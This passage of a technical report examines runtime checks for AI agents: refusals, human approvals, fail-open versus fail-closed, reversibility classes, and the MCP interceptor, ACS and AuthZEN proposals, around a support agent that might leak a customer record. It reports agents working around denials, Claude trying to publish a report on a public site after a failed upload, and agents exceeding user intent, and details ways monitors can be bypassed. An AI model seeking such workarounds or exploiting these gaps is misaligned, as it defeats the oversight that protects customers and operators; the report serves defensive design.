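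Sometimes a program can apply a rule but can't recognize reasonable exceptions. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. NOMOS enforces a rule that money may go only to accounts the user has named or paid before. The account number appears only in the file, so NOMOS blocks the payment. It can't distinguish a genuine bill from one an attacker has altered. On AgentDojo's tasks for the chat service Slack, repairing a similar rule cut the attacks that got through from 15 of 105 to none, but also reduced the agent's success on harmless tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

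Sistla and colleagues analyzed the runs outside their main test and found that 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required someone to judge the content. For example, an agent might put a harmful change into a program it has permission to edit. The file and the program that writes to it are the same as in a harmless edit.

A second model can attempt such judgments. It can take the purpose of a request into account, and it works without detailed rules. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, the feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a model reviews each action. With its default instructions, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When it also received Tether's policy, it wrongly stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs, a lower rate than Tether's, but caught only 89.2% of the attacks. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts,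 and its verdict on the same run could change between attempts. The comparison favors Tether because it comes from Tether's developers and includes only runs that Tether can trace.

Models also make mistakes about plain facts. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, to review a sample of 160 calls, and it disagreed with their handwritten rules on 77. In 30 of these cases the transcript showed that the model was wrong, as when it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline. Another 43 were disagreements about how to interpret the policy, and three revealed gaps in the handwritten rules, so the review was still useful. A model is also slow as a permanent check. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a design in which a model reads the whole dialogue before every change, the simulations took 74% longer on average.

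A company can limit a model's role to supplying one fact, such as "this text describes a customer's purchases", and leave the decision to a fixed rule. The control is only as reliable as the model's judgment of that fact. Palumbo and colleagues also point out that Datalog cannot express uncertainty, so a classifier that is 60% sure must still answer yes or no.

The safest arrangement for the company is to let the model add restrictions but never remove them. If the model flags an email as possibly containing a record, the monitor holds it for the manager, even if the agent hasn't looked anything up. If the model classifies an order history as harmless, the email still needs approval. A stranger who fools the model can then get only what the fixed rule already allows. The named person still decides whether this accountant should have this order history, and the monitor only has to check that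 the person has approved this exact email.

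## What should happen when an action is refused or held?

Until the manager approves the email to the accountant, the monitor has to keep it from going out. Meanwhile the agent is still running, and its next step depends on what it receives in place of the tool's result. A check can respond in five ways:

| Response | What the agent learns | What it is likely to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Block without a reason | The email didn't go out | Repeat the call, or guess at a change |
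| Block with a reason | The email needs a manager's approval | Ask for approval, or try another way to deliver the order history |
| Change the action | What went out instead, if the check reports it | Carry on, perhaps on a false assumption |
| Pause for a person | Nothing until the person answers | Continue from the same point |
| Stop the task | Nothing, because the run is over | Nothing, so any half-finished work stays as it is |

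### Blocks with and without a reason

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two responses. The paper's system checks tool calls against rules written in Lean, and the tests used five Qwen models on customer service tasks from τ²-bench. In one condition, a blocked agent learned only that the call hadn't run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. The added feedback cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. With it, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the blocked actions, compared with 5.5% without it. Both percentages are low partly because some blocked actions have no permitted version.

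Explaining a refusal doesn't always stop an agent from repeating a blocked call. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that made the same blocked call until they had used up their budget. The checker kept giving the same explanation because it had no record of the calls it had already blocked. MENTOR instead offers the agent an exact call that the rules would allow, either a corrected version of the blocked call or a step that has to come first. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft submitted to an internet standards body, proposes listing the available alternatives in each denial and letting the policy take the number of earlier denials into account.

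A model receives a refusal as text, which it can ignore. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that refused, with an explanation, when a question was unanswerable. Three models then declined to answer 83.7% of these questions on average, up from 24.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still answered nearly all of them, declining 3.2%, up from 1.4%. An agent whose email is blocked can't send it by ignoring the refusal, but it may look for another way to get the same result. In one case described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which auto mode blocked.

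The support agent could similarly turn to the file-sharing tool after the monitor blocks `send_email`. The reason given for the block should therefore describe the forbidden effect, for example "this customer record may not leave the company by any route until a manager approves". According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, an agent in Codex receives an instruction after a denial not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials in OpenAI's own use.

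### Simple checks that raised task success

Blocking an action can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the cases where GPT-4o mini, a small older model, failed a task, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking therefore may get no sign that anything needs correcting.

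Four short programs, called gates, checked each call to the tools that change data. One gate checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, and another checked baggage changes against the allowance. A third blocked changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocked changes to any record the agent hadn't read in that session. Each gate read the database and the proposed call, then let the call through or rejected it with a reason, without using a language model.

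With the gates, the agent's success rate over five runs per task rose from 29.6% to 42.0% (74 to 105 of 250 runs). The 95% confidence interval for the gain was wide, from 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points, but a repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same result, a rise from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five runs with the gates, compared with 8% without them.

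Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a booking cancelled. Agents with the gates solved it in all 16 runs because the cancellation gate checked the booking itself, while agents without gates solved it at most once in 16. In another task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five runs.

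Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with the benchmark's correct solutions and found that the gates varied greatly in quality. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. The baggage gate was right only 2 of the 42 times it blocked a call.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the gates made three tasks worse, and Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test. They also tried a gate on retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests. Successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug blocked corrected retries. On a separate benchmark of function calls, their gate never blocked anything.

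They wrote the airline gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. They also didn't test whether the gain came from blocking the action or from giving the agent a reason. Sankar and colleagues found no such gain. Success was 72.7% without their checks and 70.9% with checks that gave reasons, a difference that could be due to chance. A replay identified forbidden changes in only 28 of their 1,390 runs without checks, so preventing those changes could have rescued few tasks.

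### Changed actions and half-finished work

A check could also correct a call instead of rejecting it. Sankar and colleagues built a search for small changes that would make a blocked call permissible. Of 1,613 denials, 252 were due to argument values, and the search found a permitted version for 88 of these, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search after the tasks ended, so the result doesn't show whether such corrections help an agent.

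To enforce the company's rule, the monitor could remove the order history from the email or replace the accountant's address with the customer's. The accountant would then get a useless email, or the customer would get one they hadn't asked for. It's safer to suggest the correction to the agent, as MENTOR does, and check the agent's new call.

Some agents keep proposing forbidden actions, so Claude Code and Codex both limit the number of refusals. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the check alerts a person and passes on the full history once the agent has used up its retries.

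Stopping a task doesn't undo the steps already taken. If the support agent marked the request as "documents sent" before the monitor blocked the email, the customer database is now wrong. Database engineers handle this with sagas, which pair steps with compensating actions. If a later step fails, a program runs those actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes several systems that apply the idea to agents. Here, the compensating action would be to reopen the request. But it's simpler to get the manager's approval before the agent changes anything else.

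### Pausing for a person

In OpenAI's kit for building agents, a call that needs approval interrupts the run. The kit records the pending call without executing it and gives the application the run's saved state. The application can store that state, ask the manager, and later resume the run with the answer. If nobody is available, the harness needs a default. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code in unattended runs denies calls that need approval unless something such as a rule or hook has approved them in advance.

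As in Agenra, the manager's approval should cover one exact call and work only once. Sankar and colleagues also tie each confirmation to the details shown to the user and the current version of the relevant data. In Codex, a user's override of a denial likewise applies to one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry.

Checking that the arguments match the ones approved may not be enough. A `share_file` call contains a file's ID, and the file's contents can change after the manager has looked at them. The approval should therefore include a fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents that no longer matches if they change.

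Other facts can change while the email waits. The customer might withdraw the request, or the company might learn that the accountant's address belongs to an impostor. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evaluation-execution gap. Its authors appear to be developing a commercial control for it. In 42 scripted cases, 15 approvals became invalid after being granted. Their system held 14 of the actions before they ran, but the fifteenth had already taken effect and needed a compensating action.

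The monitor should therefore check again just before it releases the email, and someone has to decide which facts it checks. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a system that rechecks the current state at the moment an action takes effect. In one test, the system let through all 700 legitimate cases, but it permitted invalid effects in 25% of the attack suite because those effects broke conditions it didn't track.

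An approved call can also have effects that nobody approved. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent marks an invoice as paid, and the database automatically creates a notification. The paper's system makes the change inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel. It compares the result with what the application approved and cancels everything if they differ. In 12 business tasks, it rejected the result in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault. This works only where a system can hold changes back, and an email server usually can't take back a delivered message.

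Sometimes it's unclear whether an action happened. If the connection drops just after the monitor submits an email or a payment, retrying might send it twice. Sankar and colleagues treat an approval as used once the call goes out, and don't automatically retry a call whose outcome is unknown.

### Do approvers read the requests?

None of this helps if the manager approves requests without reading them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't explain that. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to examine some requests more closely than others.

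An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is stronger evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers was shown one clearly dangerous command among the prompts in a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and developers may be more careful with their own code than the testers were with code that wasn't theirs. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

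People can approve actions that overreach even when they aren't tired of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group decided on all 18 actions, too few to cause much fatigue, and approved 40% of these seven. Another group could set rules in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Participants had nothing real at stake, and some of the actions could seem helpful.

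Prompts can also leave out what the approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people to approve more actions can make a system less safe, because routine prompts use up the attention they need for dangerous ones. If ten of the support agent's 1,000 daily requests involve sending a record outside the company, a manager can read all ten carefully. A rule that holds every outside email after a record lookup could produce hundreds of prompts. Each prompt should show the recipient, the customer's original request and the text that will go out. The company can also test the manager's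 attention with an occasional fake request that should be refused, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The same paper recommends that approvers not benefit from what they approve, which would rule out a manager whose bonus depends on closing requests quickly.

### When the check is slow or down

If the check crashes or times out, the company has to choose between failing open, which lets the action through, and failing closed, which blocks it. For a harmless read, such as looking up the store's opening hours, failing open carries almost no risk, while failing closed leaves customers without an answer until the check works again. If the action would permanently delete a customer's account, failing closed only delays the deletion, but failing open could destroy the account before anyone notices that the check is down. Failing open also lets anyone who can overload the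 check bypass it.

Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, meaning that they let an action through when the gate itself fails, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. LeanGuard fails closed, blocking the action instead, and treats missing or unreadable data as an error. It stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of faults in the software that connects it to the tools. Yan's prototype asks the user when its classifier fails, which is reasonable for an occasional error but could produce too many requests to handle during a long outage. At least one proposed standard makes the choice between failing open and failing closed a setting, called `failOpen`.

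The agent should be able to tell a timeout from a denial, because retrying later makes sense only after a timeout. Codex reports the two separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

Some reads affect later decisions. If the check is down when the support agent looks up a customer record, and the lookup goes ahead, the session state may not show that the agent has read a record. When the check recovers, it could then allow the email. A company that lets lookups fail open should have the harness mark the session as containing a record whenever the check gives no answer.

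### Can anyone undo it?

To decide whether an action can fail open, it's more useful to ask whether somebody could undo a mistake than to go by the tool's name. A tool called `update_record` might correct a typing error or erase a customer's only address. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes, which its software assigns from a call's tool and arguments. The examples below are for the support agent.

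| Class | Condition | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up opening hours | Act |
| Restorable | Someone saved the earlier state, the agent can put it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing an internal draft | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further step leads to an acceptable result at a known cost | Ordering a replacement that the company can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
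| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Locking a customer's account | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Emailing an order history | Never without approval |

The same action can belong to different classes in different settings. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers. Undoing an action can also cause damage. When they restored a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited, the later edits were lost in every trial. To undo an action safely, a system has to check for later changes and sometimes leave the decision to a person.

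Classifying tools takes judgment. Sufi reviewed 148 of the software's draft ratings with the help of an AI model and agreed with only 75. A company should therefore classify the few tools it uses itself, based on what it knows about its backups and permissions, instead of relying on a general list.

People also disagree about how to classify messages. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a mistaken notification as something a cancellation message can make up for. That seems right for a wrong delivery date, but a second email can't make the accountant forget an order history. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

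A note about a late parcel is also irreversible by that definition, but hardly anyone would mind if it went out by mistake. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that considering reversibility doesn't replace assessing how serious the harm would be. A working check can use both reversibility and seriousness, and let the parcel note through. If the check is down, nothing can reliably distinguish the note from an email containing an order history, so the company has to hold all outside email until the check works again.

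The company can make some other actions easier to undo. For example, a deletion tool could move records to a holding area for 30 days, as long as the agent has no permission to empty it. Few agent systems can reverse an effect that has already reached the outside world, which the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found to be the rarest form of rollback. Once the accountant has read the order history, the company can only tell the customer and try to limit the harm.

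## How do proposed standards fix when a check is called?

The company can hold the accountant's email only if some program requests a decision before the email goes out. Harnesses and gateways currently request decisions at different points, and two proposals would standardize the timing. Interceptors, which the MCP project is still drafting, attach checks to MCP messages. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), released in June 2026, attaches them to steps in the agent's work cycle. Other standards, such as AuthZEN, start with the next step, the format of the request to the policy service.

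### Checks that a program can look up and call

An interceptor would be a check that a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server offers the way it offers tools, so that other programs can list and call it. MCP's *Interceptors Charter*, the founding document of a working group, defines two types. A validator inspects a message and returns pass or fail, while a mutator changes the message, for instance by removing personal data. Either can run inside another program, beside it as a separate process, or on a remote server.

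Each interceptor declares which events it applies to, and whether it handles the request, the response or both. WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026), an article from a company that sells login services for MCP servers, lists events for calling and listing tools, for reading resources, and for requests that a server sends back to the harness, such as a question for the user. A program finds interceptors with the message `interceptors/list` and runs one with `interceptor/invoke`. If the company wrote a validator for its rule, the question about the accountant's email would look roughly like this:

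```json
{"method": "interceptor/invoke",
 "params": {"name": "record-release",
            "event": "tools/call",
            "phase": "request",
            "payload": {"name": "send_email",
                        "arguments": {"to": "office@accountant.example",
                                      "body": "..."}}}}
```

The validator might answer:

```json
{"result": {"valid": false,
            "severity": "error",
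            "messages": [{"path": "arguments.body",
                          "message": "No approval on file for this record",
                          "severity": "error"}]}}
```

A severity of "error" rejects the request, but "warn" and "info" don't, so a validator that marks the leak as "warn" or "info" would only report it.

Validators can run in parallel because none of them changes the message. Mutators run one at a time, in order of priority number, because each works on the previous one's output. If a mutator fails, the chain stops and returns the last valid message. If that mutator was supposed to remove customer data, the returned message still contains it, so the harness has to treat a failed change as a refusal.

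The project's Go library, documented in *chain* (2026), also handles time limits and the proposal's `failOpen` setting, which must be off to meet the company's rule. According to WorkOS, a contributor who developed a policy gateway wants denial to be the only acceptable default. The contributor argues that a system that fails open but keeps logs may be worse than no control, because its records look compliant.

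A time limit would probably also run out before the manager answered. The validator would then have to fail the email, and the harness would have to submit it again after the approval.

### The last change comes after the last check

When a message passes from one program to another, the order of checking and changing depends on the side:

```
Harness:       change the message -> check it -> send it
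Email server:  receive the message -> check it -> change it -> run send_email
```

The harness checks a request as the last step before sending it, so that the check applies to what is actually sent. The server checks the request as the first step on receiving it, because it shouldn't trust anything that arrives from outside. For the same reasons, the server checks a response last before sending it, and the harness checks it first on receipt.

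This protects the crossing between the two programs, but the company's rule is about the email, which can still change in the last step before the email tool runs. Suppose the team that runs the email server adds a mutator that appends a customer's recent orders to every support email. The agent writes "Please see the details below" to the accountant. The validators in the harness and on the server find no customer record and pass the message. The mutator then adds the orders, and the tool sends them, even though every interceptor has worked as designed. A manager's approval of the exact text would fail in the same way, because the mutator would change the text after the manager approved it.

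WorkOS gives compression as an example of a mutator that should run late when a message is sent and early when it is received. But validators run after all the mutators on the sending side and before all of them on the receiving side. If the harness compressed its requests, the validators on both sides would receive compressed data and would have to decompress it before they could read the email.

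The Go library checks requests before changing them and changes responses before checking them, whether it runs on the client or the server. That order is correct on a server, where the example in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Interceptors* (2026) installs it. If a developer used the April 2026 version unchanged in a harness, the checks on outgoing calls would run before the harness's own mutators, so even the first check would apply to a message that the mutators could still change.

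The company can avoid most of this by forbidding mutators to change the recipient or text of an email. It can also have the email tool compare the message with the approved version just before submitting it to the email service. An interceptor can't make this comparison because no MCP message passes at that point. One developer in WorkOS's article stores separate fingerprints of what a validator approved and what the tool then ran, so a reviewer can find differences afterwards. The same method could stop an altered email if the email tool compared the two fingerprints before sending.

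### Audit mode in place of observers

The original proposal, SEP-1763 of November 2025, had a third type of interceptor, for observability. Observers would run alongside the validators, and nothing would wait for them, so a broken log server could never block a tool call. A reviewer of the Go library asked whether it would support observers. Degiorgio, one of the working group's leads, said no, because the group had instead added an audit mode for validators and mutators. Audit mode is for recording what a validator finds, while enforce mode lets the validator reject a message.

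Despite the change, WorkOS still described three types in July 2026. It advised companies to build their own checks around them, so that moving to the standard later would mostly mean renaming.

A company with a new rule can run the validator in audit mode for a month, count the legitimate emails that the rule would have blocked, and then switch the same validator to enforce mode. Testing the rule with an observer would require a second version of it. But the mode is one more setting that someone can get wrong, whereas an observer can't block anything whatever its settings. If an employee switches the record check to audit mode while investigating a fault and forgets to switch it back, the validator will log leaks without blocking them. The mode needs the same protection from the agent, and from casual editing, as the rule itself.

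### The status of the interceptor proposal

The charter lists SEP-1763 as a draft with no target date. The Go and C# libraries are in progress, and the shared program that would let a company run interceptors beside any server is only an idea. The Model Context Protocol project closed the original issue in April 2026 and replaced it with a revised text, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design note by developers who have built their own interceptor. The project's index of accepted and final proposals, with entries up to October 2026, contains none for interceptors.

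Interceptors may take a while to be approved. Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026), published in August, doesn't include them in its five priority areas, so they, like the proposed annotations, have to wait until reviewers have time. The project's rules for extensions require code like the Go library to be labelled experimental and unofficial, and a company that uses it now will probably have to rewrite some of its work.

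### Eight points in the agent's work cycle

ACS doesn't depend on MCP messages. It defines eight moments at which the host, here the harness, asks for a decision.

| Point | When the harness asks | What the policy can examine for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session starts | The agent's settings |
| `input` | When a request comes in | The customer's message |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives its input | The conversation and the tool descriptions |
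| `post_model_call` | After the model responds | The proposed lookup or email |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | The email's recipient and text |
| `post_tool_call` | Before the agent receives a tool's result | The customer record |
| `output` | Before the final reply goes out | The reply to the customer |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | A summary for the log |

A file called a manifest connects these points to policies. A shortened manifest for the company's rule could look like this:

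```yaml
policies:
  record_release: {type: rego, bundle: ./policy, query: data.support.verdict}
tools:
  find_customer: {clearance: confidential}
  send_email: {clearance: internal}
intervention_points:
  post_tool_call:
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy_target: "$.tool_result"
    policy: {id: record_release}
  pre_tool_call:
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
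    policy: {id: record_release}
```

The policy is in a separate file, written in Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent. Microsoft's email example needs only `pre_tool_call`, because its policy refuses every outside recipient. The company's rule also depends on what the agent has read, so it needs both points.

When the agent looks up the customer, the harness calls ACS at `post_tool_call`. The policy allows the result and attaches a label such as `customer_record` to its verdict. ACS doesn't store the label. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the guide to the version in Microsoft's toolkit, leaves that to the host. The harness keeps the label, and when the model proposes the email, it passes ACS a snapshot of the current situation:

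```json
{"tool_call": {"name": "send_email",
               "args": {"to": "office@accountant.example", "body": "..."}},
 "ifc": {"source_labels": ["customer_record"]},
 "approvals": []}
```

ACS picks out the arguments and adds the tool's entry from the manifest. It then runs any annotators the company has set up. These are classifiers, language models or outside services that supply extra facts. The policy receives all of this, finds an outside recipient, a record label and no approval, and returns "escalate". The harness sends the email to whatever system collects the manager's decision, or must block the email if there is no such system.

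At its release, ACS had four verdicts: allow, warn, deny and escalate. Redaction was a separate effect that could accompany a verdict. Microsoft's current documentation, *Agent Control Specification*, adds a fifth verdict, "transform", which replaces the separate effects and gives the harness a changed version to use. The toolkit's copy also differs from the original specification in how it handles evidence and approvals. ACS is still a preview, so a company should record which version its policies use.

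ACS has exactly one policy at each point, so there is no chain of validators and mutators to put in order. The policy that checks the email also decides on any change to it, but other code in the harness could still alter the email after the verdict.

If ACS itself fails, it returns "deny" with a reason that starts with `runtime_error`. Policies aren't allowed to use that prefix, so the harness can distinguish a broken check from a real refusal and tell the agent to try again later.

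### What the harness has to get right

ACS can fail closed only after the harness has called it. If the harness skips the call or ignores the verdict, the email goes out. Aviatrix, which tested ACS before its release, comments in Microsoft's documentation that a shared standard depends on the layer that enforces it. Aviatrix sells such a layer, in the form of network firewalls, but its point is sound.

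In practice an adapter makes the calls. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* recommends that adapters use each framework's own hooks instead of modifying the framework or placing a proxy in front of it. This makes adapters easier to maintain, but ACS can't check actions that the hooks don't cover. An adapter built on the tool guardrails in OpenAI's kit, for example, wouldn't receive calls to the kit's built-in shell.

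The snapshot also has to be accurate. ACS keeps no memory between calls, so prior tool calls, labels and approvals come from the harness. If the agent opened an exported customer list through the shell and the harness didn't label the result, the snapshot would contain an empty list of labels, and the policy would allow the email. ACS wouldn't report an error, because an empty list is valid input. The company can at least write its policy to deny an outside email when the label field is missing altogether. In Rego, a rule that looks for a label has no effect if the field doesn't exist, so a missing field could otherwise count as permission.

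Microsoft tests that the .NET and Rust versions of ACS return identical verdicts for identical snapshots. That matters for a company that uses several programming languages, but two harnesses might still build different snapshots from the same session. A company that moves its policy to another harness should therefore replay a few whole sessions, including the lookup, as well as single calls.

Because ACS gives the same verdict for the same snapshot, policy and annotator results, an auditor can rerun an old decision to find out why an email went through. The standard logs aren't enough for a rerun because they omit tool arguments and personal data by default. This keeps order histories out of the logs, but it means the company has to store the snapshots securely somewhere else.

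### Which actions have a moment for a check

The MCP working group aims to standardize the messages between programs, and its charter explicitly excludes the internals of particular harnesses, such as the code that runs hooks in Claude Code. ACS covers the harness's own cycle, but its check points end where a tool starts to run. The table applies both designs to the support agent's possible actions.

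| Action | Moment for an interceptor | Moment for ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Record lookup or email through a tool server | The tool call and its result | Before and after the tool call |
| Shell command that the harness runs itself | The model's response, if the harness reports it as an event | Before and after the tool call |
| Program that the shell command starts | None | None |
| Web search on the model developer's servers | Before and after the whole model call, if the harness reports it | Before and after the whole model call |
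| Question from a tool server to the user | The question, as an event of its own | Depends on how the harness handles the question |

Interceptors can apply outside MCP because the charter also covers the model's responses and events that a company defines itself. A validator could therefore read a shell command in the model's response before the harness runs it, but only if the harness reports the response as an event, and the proposal can't enforce this. Neither design allows a check on the hosted search after the model chooses a query and before the search runs.

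In both designs, a program started from the shell raises no further event, so the company still has to restrict the shell separately. *guardscope* found the same gap for checks in the harness.

The company could combine the designs by running its ACS policy inside a validator that any gateway can call. The validator would receive the email, but the gateway would have to supply the labels and approvals, which usually only the harness has. It therefore makes more sense for the harness to call ACS directly for the company's rule, and for a validator at the gateway to apply a simpler one, such as refusing unknown tools.

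### Headers that a gateway can read

MCP's revision of July 28, 2026 changed what a gateway can check. When a harness calls a tool server over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires it to copy the kind of request and the tool's name into HTTP headers, the short fields that precede the body of a web request. A server's author can mark individual arguments for copying too. If the email tool's author marked the recipient, the accountant's email would travel with these headers:

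```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_email
Mcp-Param-To: office@accountant.example
```

An ordinary web gateway can now block a tool, or limit how often an agent uses it, without reading the request body. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, writes that most companies never wrote such rules before, because reading the body was slow and many web firewalls couldn't do it. The gateway still has to decrypt the connection, since HTTPS encrypts headers too.

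The headers only partly support the company's rule. An author can mark text, whole numbers and true-or-false values to appear in headers, but not lists, so an email tool that accepts a list of recipients can't expose them there. The email's text normally stays in the request body, so a rule based on headers could stop all outside email, but it couldn't let the late-parcel note through while holding the order history.

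The gateway also needs assurance that the headers match the body, because the server acts on the body. Under the new revision, a server must reject a request in which the two differ, but older versions don't require this. Körbächer therefore recommends that gateways refuse requests in older versions or send them to a check that reads the body. Headers with non-English characters arrive encoded, so a rule that compares them without decoding will miss matches.

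None of this applies to a local tool server that exchanges text directly with the harness, because those messages have no HTTP headers. The August roadmap includes plans to use the web format for local connections too, which could eventually give both kinds of server the same headers.

### Checks without sessions

Since the same revision removed sessions, a server that needs to keep information between calls now issues a handle, such as a shopping basket's number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. A handle from the customer database wouldn't normally appear in a call to the email server, so a gateway can't use it to link the email to the record lookup. Handles also pass through the model's input, where Körbächer warns that planted instructions might expose them. A server should therefore check who is using a handle and not accept the handle alone as proof of permission.

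A trace ID might work better. The revision standardizes the fields a harness can use to send one, so that engineers can follow a request through several programs. If the company's harness used one trace for each customer request, the gateway could store "record read" under that ID and look it up when the email arrived. MCP doesn't require harnesses to use traces this way, so the company would have to control the harness. Since any copy of the gateway may receive the next request, all the copies would need access to the same store.

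Repeated calls are another complication. A tool server that needed more information used to send a separate request. Now it returns its question as an interim result, and the harness repeats the original call with the answer attached. If the email server requests a choice between two templates, sending one email takes two `send_email` calls. The harness must also repeat a call after a broken connection, using a new request ID.

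A monitor that allows one email per request could wrongly block the second call, and one that uses up an approval on the first call could send the manager the same question twice. The request ID can't identify the repeat, so the harness or gateway needs its own ID for the action. The repeated call may also contain customer data that wasn't in the first, so a validator has to read the attached answers, which are separate from the tool's arguments.

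The change also affects interceptors for questions to the user. These questions are no longer sent as separate messages, so the program that runs the interceptors has to find them inside the tool's result.

### Hiding a tool or refusing a call

Developers who work on interceptors disagree about whether to hide forbidden tools from the model or refuse calls to them. WorkOS reports the case for each. If an interceptor removes a tool from the list the model receives, planted instructions can't exploit that tool. Checking the call is more flexible because the check can take the call's arguments into account.

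The support agent needs both. The company can hide the file-sharing tool if support staff never use it. But the agent needs `send_email` for legitimate replies, and only the arguments show which emails need approval.

Hiding a tool also works less reliably under the July revision, which lets harnesses and gateways store tool lists for a period that the server sets. If the company withdraws the file-sharing tool, a harness with a stored list may keep offering it to the model until that period ends. Körbächer points out that a tampered tool description in a shared store likewise reaches every user of that store for the whole period. A refusal at the time of the call takes effect immediately, so the company should still refuse calls to tools it has hidden.

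### Rules for the proxies themselves

Even if the industry agreed on when to call a check, a gateway could still mishandle the messages that pass through it. *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in August 2026, notes that no specification defines how proxies, the programs between an agent and its tools, must behave. The draft covers proxies that convert between connection types, combine several servers, enforce security rules or help manage a system.

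These jobs can interfere with one another. If a gateway combines two servers that each have a tool called `send`, it may have to rename one, and a policy further along that looks for the old name won't match. A gateway that converts a web request for a local server may drop the headers that another check relies on. With several proxies in a row, each team may assume another team's proxy holds the email for approval.

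Gaikwad, an independent author, intends the draft to become an internet standard, but anyone can submit a draft, and this one doesn't come from an IETF working group. It is a first version and expires on February 14, 2027 unless someone renews it. Until a standard exists, a company with several proxies has to decide which one enforces the rule and test that proxy with the messages it receives after the others have handled them.

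## How do proposed standards fix the question and the verdict?

When a gateway or harness holds the accountant's email, it has to describe the email to the decision point and interpret the reply. If every policy product has its own format for this exchange, a company that changes products also has to rewrite its enforcement points. Several proposals would standardize the exchange. The most advanced is the Authorization API from AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, which also publishes the login standard OpenID Connect.

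### Four parts and a yes or no

A request in the format of Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, in *Authorization API 1.0*, names a subject (the person or program that wants to act), an action and a resource, and can add a context. A typical question is whether Alice may view document 123. For the accountant's email, the harness could send this:

```json
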